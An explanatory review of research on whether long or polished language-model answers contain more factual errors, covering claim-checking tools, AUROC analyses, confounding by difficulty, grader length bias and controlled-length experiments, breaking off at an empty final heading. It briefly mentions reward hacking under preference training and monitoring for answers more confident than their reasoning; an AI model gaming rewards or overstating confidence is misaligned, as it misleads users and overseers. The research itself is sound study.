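# Whether answer length and stylistic polish predict factual error in language model outputs

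## What counts as an error, a long answer and a polished one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these false statements factual errors or hallucinations. Few readers check an answer line by line. Most judge it by how it looks, and a long, well-organised, confident answer looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Researchers can test whether these features are related to accuracy, but the result depends a good deal on what they count as an error.

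In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru at several lengths. The answer of about 100 words gives February 2010 as the start of his term as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The answer of about 200 words adds sentences about his law degree and his standing among colleagues, but wrongly dates the appointment to 2009. If the longer answer ran to 500 words, with headings such as "Early life" and "Judicial career" and without a single "probably", which version would be more likely to contain a mistake?

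The question could be whether any given claim in the long version is more likely to be false, or whether the long version is more likely to contain at least one false claim. A model can improve on one of these measures and barely change on the other.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Both readings use the atomic claim as their unit. An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information, taken from a longer answer so that it can be checked separately. "Kakru was born in 1949" and "Kakru was born in Baramulla district" are two atomic claims. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports, and the claim-level error rate is one minus factual precision. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim.

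If an answer has n claims, each with probability p of being right, it will contain n × (1 − p) false claims on average and be free of error with probability pⁿ. When Zhao and colleagues varied the length they asked for, precision was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 26 to 41 claims in biographies of 110 to 155 words, so 20 claims for a 100-word answer and 100 for a 500-word one are low, round estimates.

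| Claims in the answer | Precision | Expected false claims | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.5% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 5.5 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5 | 0.005% |

Lower precision accounts for some of the fall in the chance of an error-free answer, but the larger number of claims accounts for most of it. Even with precision held at 94.5%, going from 20 claims to 100 cuts that chance from about one in three to about one in 300. A 100-claim answer would need a precision of 98.9% to match the 20-claim answer's 32% chance of having no errors.

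The last column assumes that errors are independent, so one false claim doesn't change the chance that the next is false. The expected number of errors doesn't depend on this. Zhao and colleagues partly tested the independence assumption by marking each claim in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 otherwise, then measuring the correlation between claims. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and it was near zero for claims further apart, so errors within an answer barely cluster.

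Errors do cluster between answers, but that calculation can't detect this because it compares each claim with the average of its own answer. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure. If half of all 20-claim answers had 99% precision and half had 90%, the average would be 94.5%, and pⁿ would predict that 32% of answers are error-free, when 47% would be. pⁿ therefore underestimates the share of error-free answers when topics vary widely in difficulty.

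The two rates can improve by very different amounts. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per answer. The improvement therefore helps someone who relies on one date from an answer much more than someone who forwards the whole answer unchecked.

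Reported error rates also depend on what counts as an error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, reports that GPT-4o made errors in 12.9% of its claims and at least one major error in 20.6% of its answers, with 6.8 correct claims per answer. If errors occurred independently across claims, about 66% of such answers would contain at least one. This is higher than 20.6% partly because the claim-level figure includes minor errors while the answer-level figure counts only major ones, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. Errors may also cluster in certain answers, which would account for some of the remaining difference. The answer-level rate in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts any error, major or minor, so the two sets of figures should not be compared.

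### How researchers check a long answer

Human checking is slow and costs money. Min and colleagues, for example, paid about $4 per biography. Automatic tools instead use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, search for evidence on each claim, and use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Four such tools appear repeatedly in this research.

FActScore, from Min and colleagues, checks biographies against Wikipedia. They score atomic claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They assume that support is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is strong outside biographies, since a wrong drug dose would count the same as a wrong middle name.

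SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both tools extract every statement, including those that can't be verified or aren't worth verifying. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping statements about one Napoleonic museum. Trivial true claims like these raise precision without making an answer more reliable.

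Their own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing an event or state in the world, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore needs roughly 60 model and search calls and 100 seconds to score a 14-sentence answer. Their single-pass replacement runs 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlate at 0.80 with the original's. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the judge, and some developers have used it as a training reward.

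BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), from Zhao and colleagues, first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then checks any unsupported claim with a single Google query. To compare it with the older tools, they had three people, who could search the whole internet, label 786 claims from 18 biographies, and they treated the majority verdict as the truth.

| Tool | Agreement with human labels | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
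|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did badly mainly because it checks claims against only one page. Taylor Hackford did direct *The Devil's Advocate*, but the Wikipedia page of the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention it, so FActScore counts the claim as an error in a biography of Flaherty. The comparison comes from BAFE's own makers, covers only biographies and leaves out VeriScore, but it is still a decent reason to prefer a tool that searches beyond one page.

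Even BAFE disagrees with the human majority on about one claim in nine, and precision falls by only four points between 100 and 500 words. The tool can still detect such a fall if its mistakes are spread evenly across short and long answers, but they may not be. Long answers tend to include more obscure details, searches find less about those details, and the tool marks a claim as unsupported when it can't find evidence for it. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 2.8% contradicted. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. "Unsupported" therefore often means that the search results were inconclusive, and anyone comparing long answers with short ones should have a person check a sample of unsupported claims from each.

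Human labels are imperfect too. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's human raters agreed with its automatic grader on 75% of claims. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the raters had.

### Precision, detail and refusals

A model can reach perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so researchers also track the detail level, which is the number of correct claims in an answer. Word count is a poor substitute because a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*).

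Many papers combine precision and detail into one number, F1@K, where K is the number of correct claims a full answer should have. Recall is the number of correct claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If K is 50, an answer with 20 claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, and scores 0.57. An answer with 60 claims, ten of them false, scores 0.91. The second answer scores higher despite having more mistakes, and whether that ranking is sensible depends on what the reader wants the answer for. *HalluLens* (2025) relays results with the same pattern from LongFact, a set of prompts calling for long factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5 out of 100, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

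It is worth checking the exact formula before trusting a score. Rajendhran and colleagues write recall with all verifiable claims in the numerator, whether true or false. With that formula, the score of the 20-claim answer above would rise from 0.57 to 0.62 if the model added 20 false claims.

None of these measures counts an omission or a refusal to answer as an error. Min and colleagues removed refusals before computing precision, which excluded 14.2% of prompts for ChatGPT but only 0.5% for the older InstructGPT. Refusals can have a very large effect on error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the GPT-5 card reports almost the same accuracy for two small OpenAI models, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on only 26%, because the newer model declined about half the questions and o4-mini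 answered nearly all of them. A test of length and error that drops refusals, or counts them as short correct answers, will get a different result from one that reports them separately.

Throughout, answer length means the length of the visible answer, excluding the long reasoning that many current models write before it. Chen and colleagues check only the final answer, and OpenAI likewise corrects its health benchmark scores for the length of the final response. The reasoning can also differ from the answer in tone. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a final answer more confident than the reasoning that led to it among the kinds of deception OpenAI monitors for.

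### Polish, confidence and how to score them

Polish covers the surface qualities of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same. These include fluency, layout (headings, bullet points, bold type and tables), tone (warm, brisk or scholarly) and citation style (how references look on the page). Citations are only partly a matter of polish. Turning a link into a footnote changes only the surface, but adding a reference adds a claim that the source exists and supports the sentence, and that claim can be false.

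Confident wording is a separate matter. "The treaty dates from 1648" and "I think the treaty dates from 1648" give the same date, but the first expresses more confidence, and a reader may fairly hold its speaker more responsible if the date is wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence in each of 100 claims is calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are.

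AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose the score is word count, three wrong answers have 400, 250 and 120 words, and two right ones have 300 and 100. The wrong answer is longer in four of the six wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A model's confidence can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If a model states 99% confidence on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly, but every answer it gives 95% confidence is wrong.

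Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer also matters. If a dataset has equal numbers of 20-claim and 100-claim answers, and each claim independently has a 94.5% chance of being right, then length has no bearing on whether a claim is true. But if an answer counts as wrong when it contains at least one false claim, length predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.79.

### Training on preferences

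Much of the worry about polish comes from how developers train chatbots. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges see an answer's layout and tone as well as its content, and often have no time to check its facts.

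Asking people to judge every answer during training would take too long, so developers commonly use the comparisons they have to train a reward model, which scores new answers by predicting human preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the judges preferred long answers, the reward model can learn that preference. Reward hacking means raising the score without getting better at what the designers wanted it to measure.

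Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a reference model, usually the one that training started from, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Truth enters only through whoever, or whatever, did the choosing. If the chosen answers in the data are mostly longer, or have more headings, the model can lower its loss by writing longer answers with more headings.

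## How to test whether longer answers are wrong more often

Preference training can make answers longer, but longer answers aren't necessarily less accurate. A quick test is to check whether the wrong answers in an existing set tend to be longer than the correct ones. The result is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the question, the task and the model can each affect both length and accuracy.

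### The procedure

1. Label each answer right or wrong, using people or an automatic grader that people have checked on a sample. For answers with many claims, also record the share of claims that are false.
2. Record the length of the visible answer in words or tokens (the words and word pieces that models read and write). Note the question type, the task, the model and the prompt as well, and mark refusals.
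3. Treat length as a risk score and compute its AUROC over all the answers. A value above 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to be longer.
4. Compute the AUROC again within each question type, task and model, and within combinations of these where enough answers remain.
5. Run the analysis once with refusals counted as errors and once without them.

Step 4 needs a lot of data. If length has no real effect, the AUROC for a group of 50 wrong and 50 right answers will fall between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time. With 200 of each, that range narrows to 0.44 to 0.56. Small groups can still contribute to an average that weights each group by its number of wrong–right pairs.

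To see why step 4 matters, suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gives short answers to most of the easy questions and long answers to most of the hard ones.

| Questions | Short answers | Wrong | Long answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 12 (12%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

Over all 200 answers, long ones are wrong almost three times as often as short ones, and length has an AUROC of 0.65 for predicting error (counting ties as half). But within both the easy and the hard questions, long and short answers are wrong equally often, so the AUROC in each group is exactly 0.5. Difficulty is a confounder because it raises both length and error. Making this model write shorter answers would not remove any of its 45 errors.

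Few datasets record question difficulty, so a tester needs another way to control for it. One option is to put the same questions to several other models and group the questions by how many of those models get them wrong. Another is to sample ten or twenty answers to each question from one model, then compare the lengths of the right and wrong ones. This holds the question fixed, but an answer may still be long because the model happened to start on an uncertain line of reasoning. To rule that out, the tester has to vary the length deliberately.

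### Conflicting results on short factual questions

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, put about 11,600 short factual questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference answer. When the prompt included five worked examples, length alone predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral.

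They compared this with semantic entropy, a well-known way to detect errors. It requires sampling several answers to the same question (ten in this case) and grouping the ones that mean the same thing. If P(C) is the probability of group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero if every sample means the same thing, and it grows as the samples spread over more meanings. Its mean AUROC was 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral. Length therefore achieved 63% of semantic entropy's lead over guessing for Llama and 83% for Mistral, at almost no cost. Averaging the length of the ten samples did better still, with 0.72 and 0.71.

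In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B. They included the number of tokens and the number of characters as baselines. When a language model judged whether answers were correct, these two length baselines ranked last.

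These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a score can rank last and still do better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). In the main comparison by Janiak and colleagues, plain length also ranked last of eight scores for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.67. For Mistral, though, it beat three of the others, so some disagreement remains. Both studies use Mistral-7B v0.3 and share three question sets, but they differ in how they treat refusals and in what the model is told to write.

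Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as errors, which could make the errors look long. Their examples showed answers of one or two words, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". Refusals made up about 27% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open, 27% on SQuAD and 8% on TriviaQA. If every refusal were longer than every right answer, dropping them all would lower Llama's mean AUROC from 0.67 to about 0.58, so refusals might explain half of Llama's result. Mistral refused far less often, and the same worst case would lower its AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.68.

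The prompts probably matter more. Janiak and colleagues told the models to answer "as briefly as possible", so a right answer could be a single word, and a longer one often meant that the model had ignored the instruction. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". Under that prompt, right answers, wrong answers and refusals should all be about one sentence long, so length would do little to distinguish them. When Janiak and colleagues removed the five examples of very short answers, length's AUROC fell to 0.64 for both models, which fits this explanation. Running both prompts on Mistral-7B v0.3 with the same grader would test it and take little compute.

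### When the grader is biased by length

The choice of grader can also create a link between length and error. Many researchers grade short answers by counting the words each answer shares with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It calculates that sequence's length as a fraction of the answer's word count and as a fraction of the reference's word count, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions.

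Janiak and colleagues give the example of a model asked when Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The reference answer is "1813", and the model gives that year in a 12-word sentence. The fraction of the model's words that match the reference is 1/12, and the fraction of the reference that appears in the model's answer is 1, so the score is 0.15. The team treated any score below 0.3 as an error, as some earlier researchers had, so this correct answer counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words falls below that threshold, even if it is correct.

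A grader like this penalises long answers, and a length-based detector flags them, so the two will agree even when neither has found an error. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias and prove that it distorts comparisons between detectors. Their proof separates two cases.

In the first, the grader makes mistakes at random. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

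measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 appears to have an AUROC of 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best detector still has the highest score, given enough data.

In the second case, the grader's mistakes depend on something the detector also uses, such as length. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is long. Length has no relation to error, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader mistakenly marks 20 of the 50 long right answers as wrong. It has then marked 70 long and 50 short answers as wrong, and 30 long and 50 short answers as right. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.60, and a larger sample would have the same bias.

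Length can also affect the scores of detectors that don't explicitly measure it. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 5-token answer scores 77% and a 20-token answer scores 36%, so the longer answer looks less certain only because it is longer. Janiak and colleagues found that Eigenscore, a detector that measures how consistent a model's internal states are across samples, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

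Their results show that the distortion can be large. With no examples in the prompt, length had a mean AUROC of 0.91 for Mistral when answers were graded with ROUGE-L, but 0.64 when they were graded with GPT-4o-mini. The figures for Llama were 0.79 and 0.64. Grading by word overlap thus nearly tripled length's apparent advantage over random guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) for Mistral.

They also ran a repetition experiment, duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers to add words but no information. As they repeated the text up to four times, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on NQ-Open, from 0.84 to 0.95 on SQuAD and from 0.84 to 0.92 on TriviaQA. They don't name the detector behind these figures, so the exact mechanism is hard to trace. But the facts in the answers stayed the same, so the detector can't have become better at finding false ones. The experiment is good evidence against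 grading with word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE, but it doesn't show whether real long answers contain more errors.

Language models make better graders. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Model-based graders agreed with those people most closely, and the graders' scores did not clearly depend on length. Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers, then measured each grader's agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 and ROUGE scored 0.14. The team had picked answers on which these two graders disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

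Model graders can be biased by length. A grader that favors long answers, for example, would miss some of the errors in them. When people check the grader on short and long answers, they should therefore look for both wrong answers it passed and right answers it failed. If either mistake is more common at one length, the AUROC of length partly reflects the grader's bias.

### Extra words as a sign of uncertainty

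With a better grader, Janiak and colleagues still found that wrong answers were longer. This may be because models use more words when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model told to be concise writes something that could be shorter without losing meaning. They compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

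One study tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The questions came from five datasets, most of which required finding a fact in a long document, and every reference answer had at most three words. The models were told to answer with a single phrase if possible, and any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose.

Verbose answers ranged from 14% of Llama 3 70B's answers to 74% of Mistral-7B's. GPT-4o averaged 29% but reached 50% on questions about books and films. The team read the verbose answers that weren't fully correct and found five patterns: repeating the question, listing several candidates, adding details, adding formatting and giving vague replies. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset, one model answered "It is very large" instead of "3029".

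To compare accuracy, Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Extra words can raise this score but can't lower it, yet verbose answers still scored 12 points lower on average. The gap was largest for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, at 28 points. Verbose answers did better in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 9 points higher when it was verbose on questions about books and films.

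Each of these comparisons uses one model and one dataset, so differences between models can't explain the gap, but the difficulty of individual questions still could. The team's other measurements support this explanation, since uncertainty rose with answer length in the four models they checked and jumped at around three tokens. They suggest that when a model is uncertain, its probability for the first token spreads over many options, and no informative word stands out. The model then often begins with a safe word, such as one from the question, and needs more words to finish the sentence.

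If that is right, the extra words are a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, and cutting them would remove a useful warning while leaving the wrong answer in place. Zhang and colleagues passed a question to a stronger model when a weaker one gave a verbose answer. Doing this with Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave better results than either model achieved alone. The method depends on asking for a very short answer, though, so that a reply of even four words may suggest hesitation. Length isn't a sign of hesitation when the request is for an explanation that might take 400 words.

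### Mixed question types and mixed models

Pooling can mislead even more when answers range from one line to a full report. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. Five of them (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL) write free text, while BiomedCLIP only matches an image to a fixed list of findings. In three separate prompts for each image, the models were asked to answer yes or no about a single finding with a brief explanation, describe all findings, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). A keyword program marked an answer as wrong if it invented a finding or missed one.

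The table gives their AUROC for each prompt, with error rates and lengths averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | Answers with an error | Mean length in characters | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on one finding | 33% | 263 | 0.45 |
| Describe all findings | 87% | 1,284 | 0.65 |
| Differential diagnosis | 95% | 1,585 | 0.79 |
| All three together | 72% | 1,044 | 0.78 |

The yes-or-no prompt produces much shorter answers than the other two prompts, and those answers are much more often right. A rule that ignored length and flagged every answer to the other two prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with the pooled 0.78 for length. Wang and Li recommend length as a warning signal for clinics, with a cut-off of 745 characters that catches 69% of wrong answers and passes 89% of error-free ones. Much of that success must come from separating yes-or-no answers from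 reports.

They also report AUROCs of up to 0.91 for individual models and 0.77 to 0.80 among X-rays of similar complexity. Both breakdowns still mix the three prompts, so they have the same weakness.

A fair test has to compare answers from the same model to the same prompt, because differences between models can make length look predictive even within one prompt. For the differential diagnosis prompt, length predicts error with an AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. BiomedCLIP's answers average 128 characters and 79% contain an error, while the other models average at least 1,399 characters and have error rates of 97% to 99%. BiomedCLIP supplies about two-thirds of the error-free answers to this prompt. Predicting error only from whether an answer came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77, nearly as high as using length.

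*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) treats four tasks separately and averages the AUROC of length over three models that are now old (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B).

| Task | What counts as an error | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from supplied documents | Any statement that the documents don't support | 0.69 |
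| Short factual questions | A wrong answer, with refusals left out | 0.61 |
| Long factual answers | An F1@32 below 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Questions about things that don't exist | Failing to reject the premise | 0.70 |

Much of this variation comes from how each task defines an error. When a question asks about something that doesn't exist, the right answer is a refusal, which can be short, while a made-up description takes more space. For long factual answers, F1@32 counts detail as well as precision, so a longer answer can make up in detail what it loses in precision. Answer length also varied less on this task than in the writing from documents. The 0.61 on short questions is relevant to the earlier disagreement because it shows that length can help predict error even without refusals.

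The rise was steepest when models wrote from supplied documents. These answers come from RAGTruth, where people marked every passage the documents didn't support, including true ones. Agnimo and colleagues sorted Llama-2-13B's answers by length into five equal groups. In the shortest fifth, 27% of answers had an unsupported passage, compared with 85% in the longest. For this model, length predicted unsupported passages with an AUROC of 0.75, better than every uncertainty estimator they tried.

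Within each fifth, however, length predicted errors little better than chance, with mean AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. AUROCs this low are expected even if the link is real, because answers in the same fifth have similar lengths. If the error rate rose steadily from 27% to 85% across the five groups, and at the same pace within each one, the AUROC within a fifth would average about 0.56. To test whether something else causes the link, a tester has to group answers by the suspected cause instead of by length.

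Two such causes are plausible here. First, each label covers a whole answer, so a longer answer has more chances to be marked wrong. If every sentence were equally likely to contain an error, this would explain the whole rise only if answers in the longest fifth were about six times as long as those in the shortest. Counting unsupported passages per 100 words would test this. Second, the answers come from three kinds of task: summarising, answering questions about a passage, and writing text from structured data. If one kind tends to produce answers that are both long and error-prone, it would create part of the rise by itself, as the prompts did with the X-rays.

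### Comparing models with one another

When different models are compared, those that write longer answers can be wrong less often. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 413 legal research questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026, with tools for searching the web and case law. An answer passed only if its cited sources checked out and it met every criterion that practising lawyers had set, nine on average. Models that wrote longer answers tended to pass more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

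GPT-5.4-mini wrote about 350 words per answer and passed 12.6% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words and passed 38.5%. But GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% with only about 990 words, and the lawyers' reference answers averaged 536 words. Drozdov and colleagues think length and pass rate are correlated because stronger models happen to write more. In the sample answers they read, most of the extra length was headings, background and step-by-step treatment of points that nobody disputed. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 models, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

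The grading also favours long answers. An answer fails if it leaves out a required point or includes a false one, so a short answer that is entirely true can still fail. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of factual error, though a sensible one for a lawyer who needs a complete answer.

This is consistent with the finding that a single model's wrong answers tend to be longer. A strong model might average 1,500 words and a weak one 500, while each writes more than usual on the questions it gets wrong. Longer answers would then go with higher accuracy across models but lower accuracy within each one. The comparison within a model is the one that matters to someone who uses only that model.

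Of the studies in this section, only *Legal Research Bench* covers models released in 2026, and its length analysis compares models rather than answers from the same model. A tester could use its graded answers to check whether a single model's longer answers are wrong more often. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate of the 13 models, passed about 177 questions and failed about 236. That is enough to detect an AUROC above roughly 0.56 if the answers are analysed together, and a breakdown by area of law would help separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Since most failures involve missing material, the tester would first need to relabel the answers for false statements alone.

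## What happens to accuracy when length is changed on purpose

A tester can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by asking the same model the same question several times and changing only the length requested. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the length itself, or from what the model adds or leaves out to reach it.

### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o. They asked for biographies of 183 people, from the famous to the obscure, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They kept the question the same but added an instruction to answer in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They then checked every claim with BAFE.

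The biographies' precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as they got longer, and more than half of that fall came by 200 words, where precision was 92.2%. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The claim-level error rate rose by roughly two-thirds in both sets, from 5.5% to 9.5% for the biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects, even though precision fell by far fewer percentage points for the other subjects.

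These averages cover whole answers, so they don't show how accurate the added text is. Suppose the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, from 20 to 100, and the first 20 claims in the long biography are as accurate as those in the short one. The short biography then has 18.9 correct claims on average, and the long one has 90.5. So 71.6 of the 80 added claims are correct, or 89.5%, and about 8 are false. By the same calculation, 96.6% of the added claims on other subjects are correct.

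The 200-word figure allows a finer breakdown of the biographies.

| Part of the biography | Implied precision |
|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 89.9% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 89.4% |

The second hundred words of a biography are already almost as error-prone as the last three hundred. On these figures, precision drops early rather than steadily, because a biography has only a few very safe claims and the rest are somewhat less accurate. Cutting a biography from 500 words to 200 therefore raises precision by 1.7 points, while cutting it from 200 to 100 raises it by 2.3.

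The breakdown is rough because a longer version isn't just the shorter one with sentences added. In the Kakru example, the 200-word biography got wrong a date that the 100-word one had right. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from longer versions getting the same facts wrong more often.

### Three explanations for the fall

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, all on the biographies.

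One possible explanation is that early mistakes cause later ones. The weak correlation between neighbouring claims, about 0.1, counts against this, but a correlation can't show whether one error causes another. To test this, the researchers made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

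| Part of the biography | Precision with original opening | Precision with altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors barely affected the next sentence and did not make the rest less accurate. But a wrong date of birth is unlikely to cause further errors, since nothing about Ford's films depends on it. A harder test would plant an error that later sentences have to build on, such as the wrong profession.

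Another possibility is that a long text makes it harder for the model to stay accurate, whatever the text is about. To test this, they asked the model for a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. They varied the length of the first section and scored only the second. The career section's precision was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section was about personal life, precision went from 92.5% to 92.8% as that section grew. So up to about 500 words, the text already written doesn't make the next section less accurate. The test didn't cover texts as long as a full report, which can run to thousands of words.

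That leaves the possibility that the model runs out of facts it reliably gets right and fills the remaining space with ones it is more likely to get wrong, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. They compared pairs of 400-word answers, each on a single topic such as early life or career, with 400-word answers that gave 200 words to each of two topics. Both sets covered the same topics in equal proportion, but the single-topic answers had to say more about each one. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Across all three pairs of topics, the gap was 2.3 to 2.9 points.

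The earlier arithmetic shows how quickly precision falls as a model keeps writing about a narrow topic. If the first 200 words on a topic are 88.3% precise and all 400 are 86.0% precise, the second 200 are about 83.8% precise. For early life and personal life, the second 200 are 79.6% precise. Length seems to matter mainly relative to how much accurate information the model can supply on the subject. This also explains why precision stayed near 92.5% for 200 words on someone's career, however much the model had already written about other topics.

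Some of the added text may be padding rather than falsehood. When asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o wrote that he grew up in a vibrant, culturally rich environment with early exposure to the entertainment industry. A search is unlikely to confirm or refute a claim like that, and BAFE counts any claim it can't confirm as an error.

The evidence for facts exhaustion is also indirect, since nobody can inspect which facts GPT-4o has learned. A tester could check more directly by turning each added claim into a separate question and asking it many times. If the model's confidence is lower for the added claims, its answers to those questions should vary more. Researchers should also repeat the experiment on newer models, because the length tests used only GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

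### When later text has to defend an earlier mistake

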